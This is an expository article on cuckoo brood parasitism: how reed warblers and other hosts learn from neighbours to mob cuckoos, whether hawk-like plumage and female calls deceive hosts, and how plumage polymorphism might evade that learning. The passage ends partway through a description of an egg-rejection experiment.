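# How birds learn from neighbours to recognise cuckoos, and how varied cuckoo plumage may defeat that learning

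## Cuckoos, their hosts and the costs of attacking a suspected parasite

The common cuckoo (*Cuculus canorus*) is a brood parasite, an animal that lays its eggs in another species' nest and leaves that species, the host, to raise its young. Common cuckoos breed across Europe and Asia, winter in Africa, and use many small songbirds as hosts, including warblers, pipits and wagtails. Each female tends to favour one host species, and her eggs match that host's eggs more or less closely. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies 1999) reports at least fifteen egg types in Europe.

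### The laying visit and the chick

A female cuckoo lays about eight eggs in a season. She comes to the nest in the late afternoon, while the host is still completing its clutch, picks up one of the host's eggs, lays her own in its place and leaves, usually within ten seconds. Birds that raise their own young take 20 to 103 minutes to lay, according to *Why cuckoos remove host eggs* (2023). For that paper, Wang, Zhao and colleagues filmed cuckoos at the nests of Oriental reed warblers in north-east China. The cuckoos took 5.3 seconds on average to lay when a host was present and 8.2 seconds when it was away. They also laid faster if they had something to bite, either a host egg or a blue stick the researchers had left in the nest, than if the nest was empty.

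Cuckoos evade host defences through both the timing of their laying and the match between their eggs and the host's. Davies describes experiments in which he and a colleague put model cuckoo eggs into reed warbler nests. The warblers threw out more of the eggs that looked unlike their own. They also threw out more of the well-matched eggs if these appeared at dawn, when warblers lay, or after a stuffed cuckoo had sat on the nest. They threw out every egg that appeared before they had started their own clutch.

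If the cuckoo egg survives, the hosts lose their own brood. The egg needs a day's less incubation than the hosts' eggs, so it hatches first. A few hours later the chick, still naked and blind, pushes the other eggs and any chicks out of the nest. The foster parents feed it for about 20 days in the nest and for another two weeks after it leaves, while it grows to six times the weight of an adult host.

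Rejecting a suspicious egg is risky when the cuckoo's egg closely matches the host's, and Davies calculates when it is worthwhile for a pair of reed warblers with four eggs. A pair that accepts every egg keeps all four if no cuckoo has laid in the nest and loses them all if one has. In a parasitised nest, a pair that rejects picks the wrong egg 30 per cent of the time and loses everything, because the cuckoo egg remains. The other 70 per cent of the time it removes the cuckoo egg but breaks an average of half an egg of its own, leaving 2.5. Its average is therefore 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs. Rejecters also make mistakes in unparasitised nests, which lowers their average there from 4 to 3.6. If a fraction *p* of nests holds a cuckoo egg, accepting yields 4(1 − *p*) and rejecting yields 1.75*p* + 3.6(1 − *p*). The two are equal at about *p* = 0.19. Below 19 per cent parasitism, a warbler with no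 other clue does better to accept every egg, so it is important to keep the cuckoo from laying at all.

### Reed warblers at Wicken Fen, and how to score a mobbing

Much of the evidence about that earlier defence comes from Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire, England, where reed warblers (*Acrocephalus scirpaceus*), small migrants, nest in the reeds. Davies and colleagues have studied the birds there since 1985, and cuckoos have become scarce at the site in that time. The warblers' territories are each 11–35 m long and run in a line along the reedy edges of waterways (Thorogood and Davies 2013, *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*), so neighbours live within sight and earshot of one another. When Thorogood and Davies broadcast the sounds of an agitated pair, warblers came from adjacent territories up to 40 m away (2016, *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences*).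 Sightings of colour-ringed birds indicate that usually only the next-door neighbours come.

Mobbing means approaching, scolding or striking an intruder. A reed warbler scolds with harsh rasp calls and snaps of the bill. To measure mobbing, researchers place a stuffed or painted wooden cuckoo against the rim of the nest, wait for the first warbler to come close, and count rasps and snaps over the next five minutes (ten in the 2016 study). The count is a reasonable measure of mobbing overall, since birds that rasp and snap a lot also come closer, posture more and attack more. Warblers also rasp at other intruders, but at a much lower rate. To check that the warblers aren't just reacting to a large object on the nest, the Wicken team also presents a wooden parrot of the same length and shape as the wooden cuckoo, which the warblers rarely mob.

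Studies measure host aggression in different ways. In *Color plumage polymorphism and predator mimicry in brood parasites*, Trnka and Grim (2013) studied the great reed warbler, a larger and fiercer relative of the reed warbler, in Slovakia and counted how many times per minute the birds struck the decoy. Differences in scores between sites may partly reflect the method used.

### Does mobbing keep cuckoos away?

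Mobbing seems to protect warbler nests from cuckoos at Wicken Fen. Welbergen and Davies (2009), in *Strategic variation in mobbing as a front line of defense*, concluded that it is an effective defence and that warblers adjust it to the local risk. They presented wooden cuckoos at 191 nests, and pairs that mobbed were three to four times less likely to have a cuckoo lay in their nest, as Scientific American's *Mob Scene* reported. The benefit appeared at high-risk sites, which have trees and bushes from which a cuckoo can watch unseen, but where cuckoos seldom laid, mobbing seemed if anything to attract them.

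This is a correlation, since researchers cannot assign warblers to mob or keep quiet, and mobbers might be better parents in other ways. But the most obvious bias should have weakened the finding, because pairs with riskier nests were more likely to mob, which on its own would make mobbers look worse off. Mobbers also do not seem to be more vigilant in general. In the 2016 study, 2 of the 10 pairs that mobbed later rejected an egg from their clutch, compared with 3 of the 8 that had not mobbed, though 18 pairs provide only weak evidence.

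*Evolutionary significance of antiparasite, antipredator and learning phenotypes of avian nest defence* (Campobello and Sealy, 2018) reports similar evidence from a second population, reed warblers at an Italian wetland where cuckoos laid in about a quarter of nests. Across 117 nests, the pairs that rasped most when they first saw a decoy more often escaped parasitism, as did the pairs whose rasping increased most after the researchers staged an attack at their own nest or a neighbour's. The same study found no such pattern in yellow warblers, which host the brown-headed cowbird in North America, so scolding may not work for all hosts.

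Why mobbing works for reed warblers is less clear. The cuckoo may leave because she risks injury. Thorogood and Davies suggest she may also leave because the noise alerts neighbours whose nests she might have tried next. If so, a cuckoo that persists despite mobbing may lay in one nest but spoil her chances at several others.

### What mobbing costs the host

A grey cuckoo has the grey back and barred underparts of a Eurasian sparrowhawk (*Accipiter nisus*), which hunts small birds. Several teams have used decoys to test how far this likeness protects the cuckoo. *Uncovering Dangerous Cheats*, a study of how hosts recognise adult cuckoos, explains why hosts might benefit from caution. A warbler that mobs a sparrowhawk may be killed, whereas one that hangs back from a cuckoo may end up with a cuckoo egg but can still reject it and recover at least part of the loss.

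Reed warblers can tell cuckoos from hawks at least some of the time. Davies notes that they attack cuckoos near the nest but mob hawks from a safe distance, and that they stop attacking cuckoos once their own young have fledged and cuckoos no longer threaten them. Yet many pairs in high-risk places did not mob the wooden cuckoo. Justin Welbergen suggested to Scientific American that these might be inexperienced birds that had yet to learn the difference.

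Alarm calls can also attract cuckoos. In *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention*, Marton, Fülöp and colleagues (2019) tested whether cuckoos in Hungary use the alarm calls of great reed warblers to find nests. They first provoked warblers into mobbing, using recorded calls and a 3D-printed cuckoo, and found that nearby cuckoos called and approached more than in the two minutes before. They then played recordings through a loudspeaker without involving warblers. Female cuckoos approached in 5 of 16 trials with alarm calls and in none of 16 with collared dove calls, while males approached in 7 and 1. The nests were hard to see, and only one of 16 was visible from a drone flown over and around them.

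The playback result is good evidence that alarm calls attract cuckoos, but it is less clear whether they lead to more parasitism. Great reed warblers that scolded the researchers during nest checks were more likely to be parasitised, but Marton and colleagues point out that an earlier visit from a cuckoo could have made those birds more likely to scold. *Exploiting Nest Defense Behavior of Hosts* describes an apparent case of a cuckoo using a host's defence to find its nest. A grey cuckoo in China flew down from a tree to a shrub near the well-hidden nest of a grey bushchat, and the male bushchat flew towards it and gave alarm calls from a metre away. According to the paper, the cuckoo found the nest by watching the host lunge and call, and laid in it despite the attacks.

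Predators as well as cuckoos may overhear hosts defending their nests. In the Italian study, pairs that increased their distraction displays over repeated encounters lost more eggs to predators, though the effect only just reached significance (*P* = 0.049). Campobello and Sealy found no significant relation between how strongly a pair defended its nest and how many chicks it hatched. The gains against cuckoos and the losses to predators seem to have roughly cancelled out there. A warbler that constantly mobbed everything would probably do badly.

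### What it costs the cuckoo

Hosts sometimes kill cuckoos. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Fatal mobbing and attack of the common cuckoo by its warbler hosts*, filmed four to six Oriental reed warblers attacking a female that had come to lay at a nest in north-east China in June 2022. She dropped her egg outside the nest and fell into the water, where the warblers kept attacking her for about two and a half hours. The researchers found her dead the next morning with her skull exposed. They think the wounds killed her, though they could not rule out drowning. No cuckoo laid in nearby nests for some time afterwards, probably because the dead female had held that territory.

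Wang and colleagues cite eleven other deaths of female brood parasites, most of them common cuckoos found under great reed warbler nests. Both the great and the Oriental reed warbler are bigger than the hosts at Wicken Fen, where a cuckoo is in less danger of being killed. Speed and concealment still help her against hosts of either size, and plumage that made hosts hesitate would help too.

### Two kinds of female

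Male common cuckoos are always grey, but females come in two forms, or morphs: grey and rufous. Biologists call the lasting presence of both morphs in a population a polymorphism. *Evolution and genetic architecture of sex-limited polymorphism in cuckoos* (Merondun, Marques and colleagues, 2024) describes them. Grey females look much like males, plain grey above with a black-and-white barred belly. Rufous females are cinnamon-brown, with alternating dark and light bands on their feathers. The dark bands contain the same brown-to-black pigment as grey feathers, and the light bands contain a reddish one. Rufous females are almost absent from some populations but outnumber grey females in others.

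Biologists usually explain a cuckoo's hawk-like plumage as Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species gains protection by resembling a dangerous one, called the model. The grey cuckoo's model is the sparrowhawk. The cuckoo poses no physical danger to adult warblers, but it is ruinous to their broods. Some researchers have proposed that the rufous female also mimics a predator, the kestrel, which is less dangerous to adult warblers than the sparrowhawk is.

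Mimicry of a hawk might explain why a cuckoo is grey, but not why a population keeps two forms of female, since the more successful form ordinarily replaces the other. The usual answer is negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a form does better the rarer it is. If nine in ten females in a marsh are grey and warblers mostly mob what they have met before, a rufous female will reach more nests unmolested than a grey one. If daughters have their mothers' colour, rufous birds will then become more common. As rufous birds spread, more warblers learn to recognise them and the advantage shrinks. The mix settles where the two forms do equally well, which can preserve both for a long time, according to *Color variants in cuckoos*, a release from LMU Munich. Biologists also call this apostatic selection when it results from how enemies recognise their targets, as in this example.

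Harassment by male cuckoos could also favour the rarer female morph. Harassment harms females to some extent, and if males harass the more common morph more, the rarer one benefits regardless of how the warblers behave. Merondun and colleagues list both host behaviour and male harassment as explanations, and the two are compatible.

### What neighbours might add

How a warbler learns to recognise a cuckoo matters for the host-based explanation. The warbler can get personal information by seeing a cuckoo on the rim of its own nest, or social information by following rasp calls over the boundary and finding its neighbours scolding a cuckoo. Personal information is hard to get when the visit lasts ten seconds and the visitor may be a hawk, so social information is easier and safer to collect. Davies and Welbergen (2009), in *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, found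 that reed warblers act on social information.

Rose Thorogood and Davies combined these ideas after a 2012 experiment with both morphs. In a University of Cambridge release, Thorogood said hosts learn so specifically that "this social learning then selects for alternative cuckoo disguises". The hypothesis is that cuckoos are hard to recognise because they resemble hawks, that neighbours help hosts overcome this difficulty, and that a second morph escapes because the neighbours have been mobbing the first. The last step is the most open to doubt, because it requires warblers to be wary only of the form they have learned to recognise. If warblers that have watched their neighbours mob a grey cuckoo will also attack a rufous one, the rufous female gains no such advantage.

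## Decoy experiments on whether hawk-like plumage protects cuckoos

The account of how neighbours might favour a second morph starts from the claim that hosts find it hard to tell a grey cuckoo from a sparrowhawk. Alfred Russel Wallace wrote about the likeness in 1889. York (2021), in *The Evolution of Predator Resemblance in Avian Brood Parasites*, lists similarities in overall size and shape, flight pattern, yellow legs and eye rings, and dark bars across the chest. But a likeness that is obvious to people may not affect how a warbler behaves, and it could have evolved for some reason other than fooling hosts. Researchers have therefore altered the plumage of decoys and watched how small birds respond.

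### Barred and unbarred decoys

Nick Davies and Justin Welbergen first tested great tits and blue tits, which sparrowhawks hunt but cuckoos in Europe do not use as hosts. These tits nest in tree holes that a female cuckoo cannot enter, so they have had no reason to evolve a way of telling cuckoos from hawks. For *Cuckoo-hawk mimicry* (2008), the researchers set up peanut feeders in and around Cambridge and showed the tits stuffed cuckoos and sparrowhawks, with collared doves and teal as harmless controls. The cuckoo alarmed the tits as much as the sparrowhawk did, and they visited the feeders less both while it was there and afterwards. The doves and teal had no such effect.

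Davies and Welbergen then changed the decoys' underparts. The tits treated a cuckoo without bars like an "innocent" dove, as Welbergen put it in Scientific American's *Faux Hawk*. A dove with bars added caused little alarm, while a sparrowhawk without bars caused as much as an ordinary one. Bars seem to frighten tits only on a bird that already looks somewhat like a hawk. A cuckoo needs them because, unlike a real hawk, it has too few other hawk-like features to alarm the tits.

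Like tits, bushtits react this way despite having no history of parasitism. When a common cuckoo strayed to California, they repeatedly gave alarm calls at it, although they live far from the cuckoo's normal range.

However, birds that respond with equal alarm to a cuckoo and a hawk may still be able to tell them apart. In *Alarm call-based discrimination between common cuckoo and Eurasian sparrowhawk* (2017), Yu and colleagues showed great tits in China a stuffed cuckoo, sparrowhawk and dove. The tits behaved much the same towards all three, but their alarm calls had more notes when the decoy was a sparrowhawk. In playbacks, other tits responded more strongly to the sparrowhawk calls than to the cuckoo calls. A researcher who recorded only behaviour would therefore have wrongly concluded that the tits could not tell the difference. These findings may not fully apply to the Cambridge tits,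 because cuckoos have been recorded parasitising tits in Asia.

Experiments on tits also cannot show whether the plumage helps a cuckoo to lay. To investigate this, Welbergen and Davies (2011), in *A parasite in wolf's clothing*, placed stuffed cuckoos at reed warbler nests and again altered the underparts. The warblers were more reluctant to approach and mob a cuckoo with bars than one without. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain this, because the unbarred cuckoo was the less familiar sight. This is the most direct evidence that barring protects a cuckoo from a host.

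Reed warblers mobbed cuckoos about three times as intensely as hawks, according to York, so they often recognise a barred cuckoo rather than taking it for a hawk. The bars seem to make the warblers less sure, or slower to act.

### Two ways to be wrong

To human eyes, a cuckoo is not a very good copy of a sparrowhawk. The copy may not need to be better, because attacking a hawk by mistake can be far worse for a warbler than sparing a cuckoo by mistake.

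Suppose a grey, barred bird appears at the nest and the chance that it is a hawk is *h*. Let *B* be what the warbler gains on average by attacking a cuckoo, and *D* what it loses on average by attacking a hawk. Attacking is worthwhile when (1 − *h*)*B* is greater than *hD*, so *h* must be below *B*/(*B* + *D*). If *D* is nine times *B*, the warbler should attack only if the chance of a hawk is under 10 per cent. A cuckoo would then be protected if its plumage raised that chance to just over 10 per cent, even if the warbler still thought it was probably a cuckoo. If *B* and *D* are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, and if *D* is a tenth of *B*, the warbler should attack even when the bird is 90 per cent likely to be a hawk. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured *B* and *D* in the same units.

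The warbler could reduce its uncertainty by looking for longer, but this is dangerous too. Davies argued in National Geographic's *Cuckoos mimic hawks to fool small birds* that small birds cannot safely spend long studying a possible hawk, which is why an imperfect resemblance can work. *Hawk models, hawk mimics, and antipredator behavior of prey* (2015) offers some evidence that delay is dangerous. In it, Møller, Stokke and Samia describe a strong pattern across small European birds, in which the species that let a threat come closest before they flee are the ones that sparrowhawks catch most.

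The chance *h* depends on looks, but it should also be higher where hawks are common and cuckoos are scarce. Caution makes sense at Wicken Fen, where cuckoos lay in only about 5 per cent of nests and sparrowhawks eat warblers. In a marsh with many cuckoos and no hawks, a warbler could attack every grey, barred bird at little risk.

### Mimicry or camouflage

Cuckoos and hawks might also have evolved barred plumage independently because it is good camouflage. A cuckoo has to watch nests without being seen, a sparrowhawk relies on surprise, and both spend much of their time among trees. Under this explanation, hosts had little influence on the resemblance.

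Comparisons between species suggest that camouflage is not the whole explanation. Barred underparts are more common in parasitic cuckoos than in those that raise their own young, and they evolved after parasitism did. Gluckman and Mundy (2013), in *Cuckoos in raptors’ clothing*, used digital image analysis to compare the barring of cuckoos from all five barred genera of Old World parasites with that of up to eight birds of prey from the same region. Most of the cuckoos matched most of the birds of prey on at least one feature of the pattern, and three of the five closely resembled a local bird of prey on every feature. The birds of prey that the cuckoos probably mimic were not all sparrowhawks. Cuckoos looked more like local birds of prey than like those from elsewhere, and the University of Cambridge's *Cuckoos impersonate hawks by matching their outfits* reports that the researchers were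 surprised to find no match at all between cuckoos and birds of prey from different regions.

Mimicry predicts this local match, because a warbler has no reason to fear a hawk that it and its ancestors never met. Camouflage could also produce a local match if birds in the same region hide against the same backgrounds. But habitat did not appear to influence the similarity in most of the species Gluckman and Mundy studied. Their sample of five cuckoo species is small, though, and broad habitat categories may miss differences in light and vegetation that affect camouflage.

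The decoy experiments are harder to explain by camouflage. If bars made the cuckoo difficult to see, warblers should have failed to notice a barred decoy and approached it freely, but they kept away. The tits were alarmed, so they must have noticed the decoy too.

Bars could still serve as both camouflage and hawk mimicry. York suggests that they may hide a bird at a distance and become conspicuous close up, or stand out on a still bird and blur on a moving one. A cuckoo might then benefit from camouflage while she watches from a tree and from mimicry once she reaches the nest. York also doubts that "Batesian mimicry" is the right label, because the theory normally assumes that mimics harm their models, and it is hard to see how cuckoos harm hawks. If small birds grew used to hawk-like shapes because of cuckoos, hawks would catch them more easily. York still accepts that the likeness protects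 cuckoos.

### Hosts that attack anyway

The plumage does much less for cuckoos that use aggressive hosts. In 2012 Trnka and Prokop found that great reed warblers attacked both stuffed cuckoos and stuffed sparrowhawks, but attacked the cuckoos more. Trnka and Grim also placed the two decoys at a nest together. In 96 per cent of 23 such tests, the warblers struck the grey cuckoo more than the sparrowhawk. They did not regard the sparrowhawk as harmless either, since they struck it more than a dove in 93 per cent of 14 tests. (Trnka and Grim tested the proposed likeness between rufous cuckoos and kestrels in the same way.)

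Oriental reed warblers in Hebei province, China, were less discriminating. In 2016, researchers showed them decoys one at a time at 31 nests, and the birds at 28 of the nests attacked at least one. The type of decoy (cuckoo, sparrowhawk or dove) made no significant difference, and birds attacked even the dove at 18 nests. Neighbours joined in 69 per cent of the attacks, and in one case 11 neighbours took part. When shown two decoys together, the warblers clearly preferred to attack a cuckoo rather than a dove, but at 22 nests they showed no significant preference between a cuckoo and a sparrowhawk.

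The warblers failed to distinguish the cuckoo from the hawk, as one would expect if the mimicry were good, but this confusion is of little use to a cuckoo if the hosts attack hawks too. The sparrowhawk may still have frightened the warblers somewhat, because they attacked the cuckoo much less when it stood beside a hawk than beside a dove.

The usual reply is that hawk mimicry works only on hosts for which attacking a hawk is risky. In the calculation above, *D* is small for a big, fierce bird with many helpers. It may be especially small in Central Europe, where *Uncovering Dangerous Cheats* reports that none of 85,256 identified sparrowhawk prey items was a reed warbler or close relative. Sparrowhawks also do not seem to breed at the Slovak site where Trnka and Grim worked. The reply is therefore plausible but hard to test, because the Slovak birds differ from the Wicken ones in species,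 size and exposure to hawks, and any of these differences might explain why they attack. A better test would compare one host species in places with and without sparrowhawks.

Fork-tailed drongos in Zambia fit the reply well. They are the main host of the African cuckoo, which looks much like the common cuckoo, and they readily attack birds of prey. In *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry*, Attwood, Lund and colleagues (2023) tied 3D-printed models about two metres from 93 drongo nests. The drongos dived at the cuckoo and little sparrowhawk models to a similar degree, and rarely at the dove. With this sample, the researchers would very probably have detected a difference as big as the one a comparable study found with common cuckoos. Attacks on cuckoos and hawks generally declined after the egg stage, when the risk of parasitism has passed, while attacks on a rubber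 snake rose sharply. Attwood and colleagues suggest that drongos may treat hawks more like cuckoos than like predators.

The reply fits red-backed shrikes less well. Krausová, Veselý and colleagues (2022), in *Red‐backed shrike (Lanius collurio) versus common cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, placed one textile decoy at each of 88 nests in the Czech Republic. Almost 60 per cent of shrikes attacked the cuckoo. They were significantly less willing to attack the sparrowhawk, and mostly called at it and flew over it. So shrikes seem to find hawks dangerous, but the cuckoo's plumage doesn't protect it, presumably because they can tell the two apart. The hawk decoy was a male with rufous on its underparts, which the cuckoo lacked. This might have helped the shrikes distinguish them, so a female sparrowhawk would have been a harder test.

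Mimicry can therefore fail either because the host isn't afraid of hawks or because it recognises the cuckoo. Recognition matters more for the argument about neighbours, since birds might learn it. The shrikes had gone at least 20 years without any known parasitism at the site, so if they learned to recognise cuckoos, it was probably not from recent cuckoos laying in their nests.

Looking like a hawk may even be a disadvantage with some birds. Swallows sometimes mob cuckoos, apparently because they mistake them for sparrowhawks. York points out that a rufous female might escape these attacks, which would give her an advantage unrelated to hosts learning to recognise cuckoos.

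It is therefore unclear why African cuckoos still look like hawks. Attwood and colleagues considered whether a drongo that thinks it has chased off a hawk might be less likely to check its eggs. They measured how long drongos spent at the nest and how often they looked at the clutch, but neither differed between the cuckoo and dove decoys, so the researchers could not test the idea. Experiments on the female cuckoo's call provide better evidence that resembling a hawk can distract hosts from their eggs.

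### The female's bubbling call

The male cuckoo sings the familiar two-note song. The female gives a rapid, bubbling chuckle, often just after laying, which is odd for a bird that has taken such care to avoid notice. Her call resembles a sparrowhawk's in pitch and rate, and York and Davies (2017) proposed in *Female cuckoo calls misdirect host defences towards the wrong enemy* that it makes hosts worry about their own safety instead of checking their eggs.

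They first played the calls of a female cuckoo, a male cuckoo, a sparrowhawk and a collared dove from a speaker five metres from each of 24 reed warbler nests. An incubating warbler normally sits low in the nest, and they scored it as vigilant if it stretched up and scanned for more than a second. The female cuckoo's call made warblers vigilant about as often as the hawk's did, and the male cuckoo's had no more effect than the dove's.

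Warblers might have reacted to both calls because they recognised female cuckoos and hawks as separate dangers. York and Davies therefore repeated the test on 60 tits at feeders, since tits in England have nothing to fear from cuckoos. The tits showed the same pattern, which suggests that they reacted to the cuckoo call's similarity to the hawk's. The difference between their responses to the two calls was not statistically significant, but only 17 tits heard the cuckoo and 13 the hawk. In the fitted model, a blue tit has about a 62 per cent chance of becoming vigilant at the cuckoo's call, compared with 88 per cent at the hawk's and 28 per cent at the dove's. The cuckoo's call could well be somewhat less frightening than the hawk's.

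The third experiment tested whether this helps a cuckoo. At each of 72 reed warbler nests, York and Davies painted one host egg brown to imitate a cuckoo's, put a wooden cuckoo on the nest, and played one of the four calls through a hidden speaker. They checked the eggs a day later, by which time predators had emptied two nests.

| Call played | Nests where warblers kept the brown egg after one day |
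|---|---|
| Collared dove | 6 of 18 |
| Male cuckoo | 6 of 17 |
| Female cuckoo | 13 of 17 |
| Sparrowhawk | 13 of 18 |

This is a large effect for a call lasting two or three seconds, but it had weakened by the third day. The warblers were still more than twice as likely to have kept the egg after a female cuckoo's call as after a male's, but the overall difference among the four calls was no longer significant (*P* = 0.078). The call may therefore delay some rejections rather than prevent them.

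The calls did not change how much the reed warblers mobbed. But in *Female common cuckoo calls dampen the mobbing intensity of great reed warbler* (2021), Marton and colleagues found that the fiercer great reed warbler mobbed a cuckoo decoy less when the bubbling call came with it. Adding a dove's call to a dove decoy had no such effect. York suggests that the cuckoo's voice may be particularly useful against hosts that its plumage fails to deter. *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior* (2022) reports that Oriental reed warblers leave the nest when they hear the call, but it is unclear whether they are fleeing or going out to attack.

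Red-backed shrikes are the main exception here too. For *Red-backed Shrikes (Lanius collurio) resist acoustic mimicry by the Common Cuckoo* (2025), Sulej, Charalambidou and Golawski played female cuckoo, sparrowhawk and dove calls at 62 nests in Poland. Shrikes reacted to the cuckoo and the hawk at rates that did not differ significantly, but they more often approached the speaker when it played a cuckoo and hid when it played a hawk, and they looked up at the sky only for the hawk. The researchers also tested 122 migrating shrikes in Cyprus, where cuckoos posed no threat to them, and 92 per cent reacted to the hawk, 26 per cent to the cuckoo and 11 per cent to the dove. This is strong evidence that shrikes can tell the calls apart.

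The call may have first evolved as a signal to other cuckoos, since females also seem to use it to attract males and to defend territory against other females. But York and Davies note that the sexes have different calls in 19 of 58 parasitic cuckoo species and in none of 32 non-parasitic ones, which suggests that female calls changed with the parasitic way of life. The call could have become more hawk-like later because of its effect on hosts.

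### What a motionless decoy cannot show

With decoys, researchers can change one feature and hold the rest constant, and they don't have to wait for a cuckoo to appear. Decoys also seem realistic enough for many purposes. Reed warblers' responses to the wooden cuckoos at Wicken correlate strongly with their responses to stuffed ones, and resemble their responses to a live cuckoo.

A decoy stays on the nest for minutes, while a real cuckoo usually leaves within ten seconds. If barred plumage works by making a warbler hesitate, the cuckoo may get most of the benefit in those first seconds, and a five-minute count of calls and bill snaps could understate it. A decoy also never fights back, so a warbler that swoops at a stuffed sparrowhawk unharmed may become bolder during the trial in a way that would be fatal with a live one.

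Decoy experiments also leave out movement. The cuckoo's hawk-like flight might frighten hosts before they see her chest, or her behaviour at the nest might give her away. Blue tits respond differently to a robotic sparrowhawk depending on what it does, so posture and movement probably affect how hosts respond to cuckoos too. A live female may present hawk-like flight, a barred chest and a hawk-like call one after another. York points out that these features could reinforce each other, in which case testing them singly would underestimate their combined effect. Alternatively, hosts may rely on one feature and ignore the others.

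Results can depend on how researchers set up and score a trial. They have put decoys on the nest rim at Wicken, half a metre away in Hebei and two metres away in Zambia, and barred plumage may look different at each distance. When Trnka and Grim rescored their trials only by whether the warblers attacked, most of the differences between decoys disappeared, because most decoys received at least one blow. A similar yes-or-no score may partly explain why the Hebei warblers seemed to treat single decoys alike.

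The main limitation of these experiments is that decoys cannot lay eggs, so they cannot show whether barred plumage increases parasitism. No one has compared how often barred and unbarred live cuckoos succeed at reed warbler nests. The evidence that less mobbing leads to more parasitism is mainly a correlation between the two at Wicken Fen.

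## Field experiments on learning from neighbours

Barred plumage makes reed warblers slower to attack a cuckoo, and watching neighbours might reduce that hesitation. If the pair next door attacks a hawk-like intruder and comes to no harm, the intruder was probably not a hawk. Researchers have tested whether two hosts, the reed warbler and Australia's superb fairy-wren, use this kind of evidence. Birds of both species changed their behaviour after seeing others mob a cuckoo. It is harder to establish what they learned, because a bird might already know what a cuckoo looks like and learn only that one is nearby.

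### Watching the neighbours mob

Reed warblers have no alarm call reserved for cuckoos. Welbergen and Davies (2008), in *Reed warblers discriminate cuckoos from sparrowhawks with graded alarm signals*, presented reed warblers with stuffed cuckoos, sparrowhawks and teal. The birds mobbed the cuckoos most, but their calls did not differ in sound from one enemy to another. In playbacks, faster calling attracted more birds. A warbler that hears its neighbours' rasping alarm calls can therefore tell that something is threatening a nest, but it has to go and see what it is. The neighbours aren't exactly teaching, since they went on calling after others had arrived and sometimes chased the visitors away.

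In *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, Davies and Welbergen tested whether birds that watch their neighbours mobbing act on what they see. They scored a pair's response to a decoy at its own nest, let the pair watch neighbours mob either a decoy cuckoo or a harmless decoy parrot, and then tested the pair again at its nest. Pairs that had watched neighbours mob the cuckoo mobbed the cuckoo more than before, but not the parrot. Pairs that had watched neighbours mob the parrot did not change their response to either decoy.

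Warblers hardly ever mob a parrot decoy unprompted, so the Wicken team plays recorded alarm rasps and bill snaps beside the decoy on the neighbours' territory. The neighbours come over at once and hop about close by, as Thorogood and Davies describe. The visiting pair hears a similar alarm whichever decoy is there.

The parrot treatment rules out two simple explanations. If alarm calls just made warblers more aggressive in general, pairs that had watched the parrot should have mobbed the cuckoo more strongly afterwards. If warblers grew bolder towards any decoy they had met before, both groups should have become bolder.

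The warblers did not learn from their neighbours to mob parrots, so they do not copy indiscriminately. The University of Cambridge announcement of the results described them as "primed" to learn defences, but only against true threats. A readiness to learn about cuckoos but not parrots would save a warbler much wasted effort after a neighbour's false alarm. Blackbirds seem less selective. The review *Social learning and culture in birds* describes a 1970s experiment in which captive blackbirds learned to mob a novel object after seeing or hearing another blackbird mob it.

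It is less clear what this readiness depends on. The wooden parrot differs from the wooden cuckoo only in its paint, but it is both green and unbarred, so either colour or pattern could have made the difference. The neighbours may also have taken little interest in the parrot, giving the visitors a poor demonstration to learn from. Warblers that already knew cuckoos to be dangerous and parrots to be harmless would have behaved the same way. An unfamiliar, harmless bird with a barred chest would be a more demanding control.

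### A neighbour's alarm against a bird's own experience

Campobello and Sealy (2011), in *Use of social over personal information enhances nest defense*, compared social with personal information in Italian reed warblers. Campobello (2008), in *A Comparative Approach to the Study of Avian Nest Defence*, describes the fieldwork, which took four days at each nest. On the first day Campobello showed the pair a stuffed cuckoo and recorded how they responded. On the second and third days she staged an attack at an abandoned warbler nest, which she set among the reeds three to five metres from the pair's own. Beside it she put a cuckoo and two stuffed warblers in aggressive postures, one on the cuckoo's back. A hidden speaker played warbler alarm calls for two minutes. On the fourth day she tested the pair with the cuckoo again.

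After the staged attacks, the warblers rasped more, snapped their bills more and changed perch more often, but they sang less and gave two other calls less often. These results compare 28 trials after training with 66 first encounters with the cuckoo, some of them from control pairs that had no training. The control pairs did not change significantly between their first and second tests, and neither did pairs whose personal experience Campobello had manipulated by simulating a cuckoo's laying or removing an egg.

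The evidence is somewhat weaker than the six significant changes suggest. Campobello tested eleven behaviours, and a strict correction for that number would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0045. Only the increase in rasping (*P* = 0.002) meets that threshold, and the speaker had been playing rasps, so the birds may partly have matched what they heard. Strikes at the cuckoo did not increase significantly. The controls also did not include a staged attack on a harmless bird, so the Wicken experiment is better evidence that the effect is specific to cuckoos.

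Campobello tested yellow warblers in Manitoba in a similar way, with brown-headed cowbirds, and found nearly the opposite. The warblers defended their nests more strongly after losing an egg, but staged attacks by other yellow warblers had little effect, significantly increasing only one of ten behaviours, close flights at the cowbird.

Campobello suggests that social learning is more useful when threats are stable, because what a bird learns from others may be out of date if threats change. The average risk from parasites was similar for the two species, with eggs laid in 17 per cent of yellow warbler nests and 16 per cent of reed warbler nests, but nest predation on the yellow warblers changed markedly between years. The explanation is plausible, but the species differ in many other ways, including how much harm a parasite does. A cuckoo chick kills all the host's young, whereas some survive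 alongside cowbird chicks.

Personal experience may also matter more to reed warblers than the Italian study suggests. In a Czech study from 2010, reed warblers attacked a cuckoo decoy more intensely the second time they saw it.

### Egg rejection after two warnings

Thorogood and Davies also tested what prompts warblers to throw out an egg, another defence that a neighbour's alarm could affect. In earlier work at Wicken, seeing a cuckoo decoy made warblers more likely to reject an odd egg when cuckoos laid in about 20 per cent of nests but, puzzlingly, not after the rate fell below 5 per cent.

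The researchers showed each of 82 pairs one of four combinations of decoys. Each pair saw a cuckoo or a parrot at its own nest, and a cuckoo or a parrot on a neighbour's territory, where recorded mobbing calls attracted the pair. The two presentations were at least two hours apart, and the researchers alternated which came first. Straight after the presentation at the pair's own nest, they drew forty small brown spots on one of the four eggs there with a felt-tip pen. They checked the clutch three days later.

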